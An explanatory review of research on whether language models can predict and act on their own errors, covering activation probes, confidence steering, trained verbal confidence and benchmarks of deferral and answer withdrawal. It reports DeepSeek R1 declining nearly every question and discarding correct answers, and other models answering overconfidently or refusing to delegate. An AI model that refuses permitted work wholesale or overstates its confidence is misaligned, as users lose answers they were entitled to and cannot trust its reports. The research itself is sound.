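Some questions are hard for models in general, but that doesn't explain many of the errors an individual model makes. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions, and on 80% of questions they are either both right or both wrong. Each model is wrong on 20% of questions, and the other gets half of those right. Someone who used the second model's results to predict the first model's errors would therefore miss half of them.

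Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for self-knowledge on these questions. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed in this sense on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. For each model, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether it would answer correctly, using either its own internal activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over all questions, a model's own activations rarely predicted its correctness much better than those of the best other model. Where the two models' results differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

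The difference makes sense if factual errors often come from gaps in what one model has memorised, while mathematical errors come from problems that are hard for all models. An outside predictor would then be most likely to miss errors specific to one model when the questions are about obscure facts. But the advantage was small, and predictions on these questions were poor even with the model's own activations. The advantage also came from reading those activations, which doesn't show that the model could report the same information in words.

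Outside predictors can also rank conditions correctly but misestimate the accuracy in each. If a weak model is least accurate in the same subjects as stronger models, the stronger models' results will identify those subjects but overstate the weak model's accuracy in all of them. Testing the weak model on a modest number of questions would show how far to lower the estimates.

Other conditions may not lower accuracy across as many models as difficult exam subjects do. In Roig's tests with long documents, for example, GLM 4.6 lost far more accuracy beyond 128,000 tokens than its successor, GLM 4.7. A predictor based on other models would correctly predict that longer documents are harder, but it could be badly wrong about the length at which a particular model stops being usable. The demand scales don't help predict the effects of fog or blurred photographs, because Zhou and colleagues tested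 only models that work with text.

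## Is there a better signal inside the model, and can training bring it out?

Small programs that read a model's internal calculations often predict its errors better than its stated confidence does, and training can teach the model to express part of this signal in words. However, the signal is weaker on unfamiliar questions. It also tends to track how firmly the model settles on an answer, so it helps little when the model is firmly wrong. Most of the evidence is about subjects and types of question, with a little about damaged text.

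### Reading correctness from activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a small program that predicts something from them, in this case whether the model's answer will be right. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

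Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, w₁ to w_d are the weights and b is a constant. To find the weights, a researcher records the activations for questions with known answers, marks the model's replies, and fits the weights so that right replies score high and wrong ones score low. This doesn't change the model. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score rises as the activations move along it.

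Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model 50 times per question and had the probe predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. A second probe, which predicted the confidence the model would state, explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

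They then measured the angle between the two directions:

cos θ = (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

The vectors a and c hold the weights for accuracy and for stated confidence. The cosine between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, so moving the activations along the accuracy direction would hardly change the reading for stated confidence.

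Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this result is less striking than it sounds. Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found the sets about as far apart as random ones. The two signals therefore have no special alignment, although their readings could still be correlated.

The result also depends on the method of measuring the directions and the wording of the prompt. When Miao and Ungar instead measured each direction by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values, the cosine was as high as +0.26 with prompts that asked only for a confidence, and as low as −0.63 with prompts that asked for a confidence and a solution in the same reply. Asking for both is closer to how people use these models.

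Probes do not always beat simpler signals. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a probe predicted correct answers better than the model's output confidence in seven of 12 comparisons.

### Steering the stated confidence

Miao and Ungar used the probe to correct what the model states. They first asked each question with 11 different notes that encouraged anything from very low to very high confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activations behind low-confidence replies from those behind high-confidence ones. The average of these differences is a steering vector v, which software can add to the activations while the model writes its confidence:

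new activations = h + α × v

Mistral's average stated confidence on maths problems was 23% at α = −0.75, 65% at α = 0 and 99% at α = 0.75.

The probe estimates the chance that the model will answer a question correctly, and the software then picks the value of α that produced that level of stated confidence on earlier questions. If the probe's estimate is 40%, the software steers the stated confidence towards 40%. The model solves the problem in a separate run, so the steering cannot affect its answer.

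On maths problems, expected calibration error fell from 15 to 4 percentage points for Llama, from 35 to 3 for Mistral and from 36 to 11 for Qwen. These figures use the average of 50 confidence statements per question, which would take a lot of compute in ordinary use. The steered statement contains no information beyond the probe's estimate, so a developer could show users that estimate instead. If the estimate is too high in some condition, steering will make the stated confidence too high.

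### Gnosis

A simple probe reads the activations at one point in the text. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a module that reads the whole answer as the model writes it. Gnosis estimates the probability that the answer is right from the last layer's activations and the attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on every other token. It compresses both inputs to a fixed size, so it takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length. It has about 5 million parameters, 0.3% as many as the smallest model tested.

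Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate copy of Gnosis for each of several models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, and left the models unchanged. They used about 14,000 maths problems and 40,000 trivia questions for training. A program marked the answers against a key, so no one had to label them by hand.

Gnosis detected Qwen3 1.7B's errors with an AUROC of 0.95 on competition maths and 0.87 on new trivia questions. A probe that read only the last token of the answer scored 0.86 and 0.71. The maths test combined contests of different difficulty, so part of the 0.95 may come from recognising the harder contests. Gnosis did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, in some tests and worse in others. On answers by gpt-oss-20B, for example, Gnosis scored 0.83 against Gemini's 0.74 on trivia, but 0.85 against 0.92 on maths.

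On maths and trivia, Gnosis was close to its best accuracy after the model had written 40% of an answer, so software could use it to stop a failing attempt early or pass the question to a stronger model. A copy trained on Qwen3 1.7B also worked on larger Qwen3 models. On maths, its AUROC for the 4B model was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a copy trained on the 4B model itself. But Gnosis needs part of an answer as input, so it can't describe a whole class of cases in advance.

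### Training a model to state its confidence

People who use a model through a chat window normally can't see its activations. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train a model to state its confidence more accurately, and preregistered the plan and the criteria for success. The model, Gemma 3 4B, stated near-maximum confidence for 98% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe on its middle layer reached 0.837.

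Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 training questions ten times each, and set a target confidence for each question, rising in steps from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all were. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but the target depends on how many answers are right, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets a target of 5%.

The planned version failed. AUROC fell to 0.509, and the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli had kept only the questions where its most common answer was right. This removed 893 questions, including all 729 that the model had got wrong ten times out of ten. Nearly all the remaining confidence targets were high, so the model could fit them by always stating 95%.

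Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, closing more than half the gap between the original stated confidence and the probe. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the gain did not come from learning the format. The trained model almost always gave its confidence as 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and on 77% of those it rated 95%, so its low ratings were useful warnings, but both numbers were too extreme as probabilities. Its accuracy again fell by 7.5 points. The result comes from one small model and one training run.

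### Accuracy and output consistency

A probe can predict accuracy well without having learned to detect errors in general. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) examined what models learn when trained to forecast their own accuracy. They used ten small open-weight models and five sets of multiple-choice questions: a broad science exam and arithmetic, each in four-option and ten-option versions, and a four-option medical exam.

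They kept whole topics out of training to use as tests. The science test, for instance, covered computer science, history and philosophy, and the medical test covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases. The arithmetic test, multiplication by a one-digit number, was closer to its training set, which included one-digit addition and subtraction and harder multiplication.

Before training, Yax and colleagues asked models to state their chance of getting each question right without answering it. Across models and tests, the correlation between these statements and accuracy averaged 0.04, where accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option when it answers directly. They then added a linear probe to a copy of each model and trained both to predict accuracy. The correlation on held-out topics rose to 0.73. Blandfort and Pawar's training instead gave models their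 average rates of behaviour.

That comparison changes two things at once, because the first figure comes from what the model says and the second from a probe. The trained copy also can no longer answer questions, so a developer would have to run it alongside the original.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option:

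consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M, where H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

M is the number of options and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j. H is the entropy, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. Consistency is therefore 0 for a model that spreads its probability evenly and 1 for a model that always picks the same option. The formula makes no reference to the correct answer. Suppose a question has four options and A is correct:

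| Probability given to A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 97% | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.88 |
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 1 |

In the last row, the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so it is as consistent as in the first row. Confidence based on consistency would therefore be the same in both rows, while confidence that matched accuracy would be 100% in the first and 0% in the last.

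Trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy on the science and medical tests, but the reverse was true in arithmetic. The table gives the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with the probe at the end or in the middle of the network.

| Held-out questions | Position of probe | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | End | 0.81 | 0.94 |
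| Medicine | Middle | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | End | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic | Middle | 0.86 | 0.88 |

In medicine, this model's trained confidence was far too high on many questions it reliably got wrong, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing.

This is probably because the arithmetic test questions resembled the training questions. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency too. Across all the tests, the less a question resembled the nearest training questions, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). When trained on science and medicine, the models learned their consistency early. They later learned their accuracy on individual training questions, but that did not carry over to new topics.

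The middle probes address the objection that a probe at the end of the network merely copies the answer probabilities, which the model computes from its last layer. With the probe in the middle, consistency remained just as dominant in science and medicine, but the advantage of accuracy in arithmetic nearly disappeared.

Yax and colleagues say the accuracy signal is like what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer similar questions. If they are right, a developer who wants a probe to track accuracy in a particular condition needs labeled examples from that condition.

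### Conditions that make a model consistently wrong

Suppose that when a model's answers on clear photographs are highly consistent, 90% of them are right. A probe that follows consistency will learn to give such answers a 90% chance of being right. In thick fog, the model might label nearly every picture "empty road" with the same consistency but be right only 40% of the time. The probe would still give 90%, so the training would fail in the condition where people need a warning.

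This is an inference, because Yax and colleagues did not test degraded input. It is plausible because some conditions, such as the darkest photographs that Ferdous tested, leave a model's answers wrong but highly probable. Other conditions make a model's answers vary. When *Unsure but Certain* swapped characters in maths problems, agreement between LLaDA's answer and ten further attempts still had an AUROC of 0.84, so a confidence that tracked consistency would have worked well there.

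Consistent errors are hard to detect even in undamaged text. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts. Semantic entropy, the variation in meaning between attempts, had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Probes of the model's activations, trained on labelled consistent errors from the same collection, scored 0.75 to 0.86 on consistent errors. So activations can contain some warning of a consistent error that a probe can learn to use. Larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors.

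A second model can also help detect errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues improved detection by having another model read each answer and adding a probe on that model's activations. A second model would help less in a condition that misled both models.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some errors resemble knowledge because they rely on the same associations as correct answers. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates the two names, and it uses the same association to answer correctly that Obama studied there. For Llama 3 8B, detection methods had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on errors of this kind and 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that did not rely on such an association.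 After the model was trained to refuse, its refusal rate was 33% for the first kind and 82% for the second.

### Detecting damage to the input

A probe might avoid this difficulty by detecting the condition itself. In *Unsure but Certain*, a probe separated clean prompts from misspelled ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. But its score depends on the question and hardly changes with the model's answer, so it was close to chance at identifying wrong answers to misspelled problems. Even so, it was the best calibrated of the scores compared, like the constant 86% in the fog example. A different probe, which read the activations for the answer and learned from 200 marked examples, raised the AUROC on misspelled problems from 0.575 to 0.665. Having the model attempt the problem once more gave a better signal, with an AUROC of 0.711, but required running the model again.

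*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) found the same split when a wrong intermediate result was put into a chain of arithmetic steps. In all five model set-ups, a probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 but was near chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. A probe that detects a condition can still be used to report average accuracy under that condition. If a developer has measured that misspellings lower accuracy from 56% to 37%, software can report that drop whenever a probe detects misspellings.

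### Results away from the training data

Researchers have tested several of these methods on unfamiliar material, but mostly by changing the subject or type of task. Miao and Ungar could still raise or lower stated confidence when they applied their steering vectors to other sets of questions, but they reported improved calibration only on maths. The table compares results on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The figures are AUROCs, except those from Stacey and colleagues, who use a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0 is random.

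| Method | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gnosis, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.95 in maths, 0.87 in trivia | 0.80 on a broad exam |
| Cacioli's second version | 0.77 in trivia | 0.62 on a broad exam |
| Probes for consistent errors, Tan and colleagues | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.79 on another collection |
| Middle-layer probe, Llama 3.1 8B, Stacey and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.46 on another collection, 0.35 on another type of task |

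The last row comes from *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), for which Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. Its figures are for short answers. The probability that Llama gave to its whole answer scored 0.57 on the same questions. This probability needs no training, so it was worse than the probe on familiar questions and better on unfamiliar ones. For long answers, the probe scored 0.32 on familiar data and at most 0.12 elsewhere, and the answer's probability was no better than chance on any of the data.

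Stacey and colleagues found that probes on the middle layers and the last layer did about equally well on familiar questions, but the middle-layer probes' performance dropped less on unfamiliar ones. New probes trained on the unfamiliar data also worked well, so the information was still in the activations, but its relation to correctness had changed. For short answers, they reduced the drop with a score that relies less on the probe and more on the answer's probability as questions become less familiar.

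*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested six methods of predicting correctness on programming tasks. In one test, the models judged whether programs were correct, and the methods predicted whether those judgements were right. None did so reliably when moved between algorithm puzzles and practical tasks. The methods transferred better when predicting whether the programs themselves were correct, largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking different programs for the same problem.

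## Do models act on what they know about their weaknesses?

Models only partly act on what they know about their weaknesses. They are more likely to decline or hand over questions they would get wrong than questions they would get right, but they often still answer too many of the ones they would get wrong, and some models answer or decline almost everything. The experiments in this section cover subjects and types of question, and none degraded the input.

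### Monitoring and control

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows two terms from the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens. Monitoring is judging how likely one is to be right. Control is choosing what to do based on that judgement, for example whether to answer, decline or ask for help.

Suppose a model answers 60% of physics questions correctly, and its user wants it to answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. If the model correctly estimates its accuracy at 60% but answers anyway, its control has failed. If it estimates 90% and answers, its control has worked but its monitoring has failed. The user sees the same wrong answers in both cases, so an experiment has to measure the estimate separately to tell which one failed.

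### What developers ask for

OpenAI announced a new version of its guidance on model behaviour on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five values in the guidance is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The guidance also tells models to seek clarification when they need it or to offer safer alternatives, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

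In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to handle the limits of its expertise responsibly. Mowshowitz writes that the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's corresponding document sets out principles and rules of action.

These are aims, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". When OpenAI tested models against earlier guidance, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover everything from safety to tone, so they don't show how often a model admits uncertainty when it should.

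### Five ways to measure confidence

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested monitoring and control together. The 16 models were mostly open-weight, and the only proprietary one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is well behind current systems. The models answered questions from a bank of 5,000 in eight domains: arithmetic, spatial, temporal, linguistic, logical, social, factual and procedural. Wang measured their confidence in five ways, each in a fresh conversation.

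| Method | What the model can do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | Stake 1 to 10 points on its answer | Wins or loses the stake |
| Skip | Answer or skip | +3 if right, −1 if wrong, +1 for skipping |
| Choose | Pick a harder or an easier question | Harder: +5 or −3. Easier: +1 or 0 |
| Tools | Use a calculator or web search, ask an expert, or flag the question for review | None |
| Free answer | Reply as it likes, while Wang counts hedging phrases and length | None |

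Under the skipping rule, answering earns 3p − (1 − p) points on average, where p is the chance of being right. This exceeds the 1 point for skipping only when p is above 50%, so the best strategy is to answer only then. The betting rule is less informative because a stake of w earns w × (2p − 1) points on average, which makes 10 the best stake whenever p is above 50%, whether it is 55% or 99%.

If the five methods measured the same self-knowledge, they would largely agree on which questions are hard for a model. Wang reports that their average rank correlation was 0.36 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.17 or less for the other seven models, including two for which it was slightly negative.

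A more basic problem is that MIRROR's main measure of self-knowledge, the MIRROR gap, doesn't take confidence into account. It is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when betting and its accuracy when answering freely. Wang interprets the average gap of 17 percentage points as overconfidence, but all 16 models were right more often when they had to bet. The gap was positive for every model, but this means little because an absolute difference can't be negative.

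### Tasks that combine two domains

The evidence on combined tasks is stronger. Wang wrote 112 tasks that each draw on two of the eight domains, covering all 28 pairs, and asked each model how confident it was that it would answer correctly. Every model averaged above 73% confidence but below 54% accuracy.

A model could make this mistake by averaging its accuracy rates for different skills when it should multiply them. If it gets 80% of arithmetic steps and 70% of social judgements right, and the errors are independent, it will get both right 56% of the time. A confidence of 75%, the average of the two, would be 19 points too high. Wang did not test whether models do this. Many real tasks combine skills, so a list of weak subjects may not warn users about those tasks.

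MIRROR reports a "compositional calibration error" of 0.43 to 0.76, which is the error on combined tasks minus the error on one of the domains alone. These values may be inflated. If each model attempted each task only once, the formula compares a forecast with an outcome of 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 50% is off by 0.5 every time. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy avoids this problem.

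### The agent test

In the agent test, Wang gave the models 597 two-part tasks, with each part from a different domain. A model could do a part itself, use a tool or defer to someone else. A domain counted as weak for a model if its accuracy there was below its median across the eight domains. A confident failure is a part from a weak domain that the model did itself and got wrong.

The test had four versions. In the last, software outside the model used its measured scores to decide which parts it could do.

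| Version | Confident failures in weak domains | Parts the model did itself | Accuracy on those parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 60.0% | 89.8% | 36% |
| Model sees its own scores | 60.5% | 84.7% | 37% |
| Scores and an instruction to use them | 51.4% | 76.5% | 38% |
| Outside system routes the work | 14.3% | 45.7% | 46% |

The first column covers all 16 models, and the others cover 11. The accuracies were calculated from Wang's averages. Showing models their scores made no significant difference to confident failures. Adding the instruction helped somewhat, and taking the decision away from the model helped most. Wang concludes that the models' problem is control and that better self-knowledge won't fix it.

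The large fall in the last row can't support that conclusion, because the router relied on accuracies that Wang had measured rather than on what any model knew about itself. The median rule also labels about half of every model's domains weak, even if the model scores between 90% and 97% everywhere. Work that the router sends away doesn't count as a failure, so a router that sent away all work in weak domains would score zero by definition.

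The last column is a fairer measure. The router took about half the work away from the models, and they still got more than half of the remainder wrong. If whoever received the rerouted work always got it right, the whole system would finish 75% of parts correctly, up from 43%. But in a separate sample of 540 parts, the people and tools that took over were right only 50% of the time. At that rate, the improvement is from 37% to 47%.

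The second row is better evidence for Wang's view, because the models had correct scores and hardly changed what they did. But they may not have known how to use the scores. A score of 45% is a reason to defer only if a wrong answer is worse than deferring, and the models couldn't tell that from the scores alone. When they also had an instruction, they deferred on another 8% of the parts.

Between the first version and the third, the models gave up 13% of the parts. If their other answers stayed the same, they would have got only about 27% of those right, compared with 36% of all the parts they attempted at first. The further parts that the router removed were no easier, with about 25% right. So models given their scores seem to have picked roughly the right parts to hand over, but they handed over far too few, which looks like a failure of control.

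Without the scores, monitoring failed too. In another comparison, Wang had software send away the parts each model was least confident about, until it had sent away 48.6% of the work, the same share as the domain router. Confident failures fell from 70.0% to 31.4%. But sending away the same share at random would have reduced them to about 36%, and a recalibrated version of the confidence score left them at 37.1%. The models' confidence therefore only very weakly predicted which parts they would fail.

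### Checking the 76%

The fall from 60.0% to 14.3% is a reduction of 76%, but other passages of the paper give smaller ones.

| Passage | Before routing | After routing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 60.0% | 14.3% | 76% |
| Estimate of failures per 1,000 tasks | 56.2% | 21.4% | 62% |
| Check on the definition of a weak domain | 51.6% | 24.2% | 53% |
| Missing responses counted as wrong | 70.6% | 34.9% | 51% |

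The third row uses the same median rule as the first, so the definition doesn't explain the difference. Wang also reports a reduction of about 60% in each of the two set-ups that had a router. The total may be higher because a third set-up, which had no tools and no router, contributed to the starting rate but not to the final one. The starting rate is also uncertain, because the 16 models' individual rates average 65.5%, and DeepSeek V3's is 100%, although the highest rate given in the text is 93.7%.

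The data have other weaknesses. Technical failures left 28% of the parts in the agent test without a response, which is why the last row matters. Wang did not finish checking the answer key, so some "failures" may be correct answers. Even without routing, Mistral Large's rate of confident failure fell from 91% to 26% when Wang raised the sampling temperature and used 100 of the tasks.

Routing lowered confident failures by between half and three-quarters in every version of the figures. A developer who has measured a model's accuracy by subject is therefore better off enforcing limits in software than just telling the model its scores.

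### The Delegate Game

Unlike MIRROR, the Delegate Game, one of two tests in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, makes clear to models how deferring affects their score. A model first sees how often a simulated teammate gets questions right. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to maximize the team's total score. The model never has to state its confidence. Ackerman had already recorded which questions the model could answer, so he could compare its choices with its ability.

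The best strategy is for the model to answer when its own chance of success is higher than its teammate's. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and its teammate is right half the time. The team scores 50% if the model answers everything or passes everything on, but 65% if it answers the easier half and passes on the rest.

An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know...*, found that eight of 11 models raised the team's score on multiple-choice science questions. Only two did so on factual questions that needed a short written answer. To separate monitoring from control, the report also calculated the correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had previously got that question right. The correlation never exceeded 0.32. A model that can answer half the questions would have a correlation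 of 0.32 if it attempted 66% of that half and 34% of the other half.

On this measure, most models had some knowledge of their limits on every set of questions, including the factual ones. Several of them did not benefit from it because they were too willing or too reluctant to answer. GPT-4o answered too many of the short factual questions, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet passed on too many. Across all the questions, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too little. The same pattern appeared when the models could pass and had no teammate to misjudge.

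The bar for attempting a question was also wrong by different amounts for different types of question. Models tended to attempt too many reasoning questions, especially those without answer options. A user who took a model's willingness to answer as a sign that it was likely to be right would be misled most on reasoning questions.

The full study extended the game to 17 models, which relied heavily on surface signs of difficulty, sometimes in place of any internal signal. After controlling for these signs, the link between a model's uncertainty and its decisions was at most about 0.5. Ackerman also found that training appears to have biased some models against delegating, which would be a fault of control that better monitoring could not fix.

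### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli's battery reverses the order and asks for a decision after the answer. It has 524 questions in six tasks, covering areas such as learning made-up words, understanding other people and comparing quantities. In five of the tasks, each of 20 models answered a question and then chose to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure is

withdrawal gap = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

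A gap of zero means that the model withdraws right and wrong answers equally often. Eight models had an average gap of at least 15 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at 39 points, and GPT-5.4's was 28. Five others, four of them Gemini models, kept at least 95% of all their answers, right or wrong.

Some of the gaps are based on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6's largest gap, 93 points, was in the task on comparing quantities, where it got only two of 88 questions wrong (97.7% accuracy). It withdrew both wrong answers and about 7% of its right ones. Cacioli also describes the ranking by accuracy as largely the reverse of the ranking by withdrawal gap, but reports a correlation of +0.16 between the two, which is close to no relation.

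In the sixth task, the models had to choose beforehand whether to answer directly, take a hint or decline. A right answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, and declining earned a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were good at withdrawing wrong answers, but they answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli takes this as a sign that judging an answer afterwards and seeking help in advance are separate abilities.

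The payoffs partly justify not asking for hints. Even if a hint guaranteed the right answer, it would be worth taking only when a model had less than a 50% chance of answering correctly without it, and these models were usually right. But GPT-5.4 earned 84% of the available credit, so it must have gotten about one question in six wrong, and asking for hints on those questions would have raised its score.

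### Declining everything

DeepSeek R1 did the opposite, declining 71 of the 72 questions in the sixth task, which includes items as easy as the chemical formula for water. In the other five tasks it withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although every answer in four of those tasks was correct. On the 116 questions about social understanding, a user who followed its withdrawals would have discarded at least 105 correct answers. Cacioli suggests that R1's long reasoning raises enough doubts to make it withdraw answers as a rule, but another reasoning model, Qwen 80B Think, kept nearly all of its answers.

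A model that declines everything gives its users no wrong answers, so it can look cautious. MIRROR's measure would even give it a perfect score, with no confident failures. But its refusals contain no more information about conditions than the answers of a model that never declines. In the fog example:

| Policy | Declines in clear weather | Declines in fog | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
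| Decline everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Decline below a confidence threshold | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

The decisions in either of the first two rows don't show that fog was a problem. Both policies are constant, so their error-detection AUROC is 0.5. With the threshold in the last row, the model at least declines more often in the condition where it is less accurate.

A model that declines nearly every question on one test may not do so on another. In MIRROR, DeepSeek R1 attempted and failed at least 39% of the parts from its weak domains, so it was not declining nearly everything there. Its refusals in the battery seem to depend more on how Cacioli asked the questions than on their subjects.
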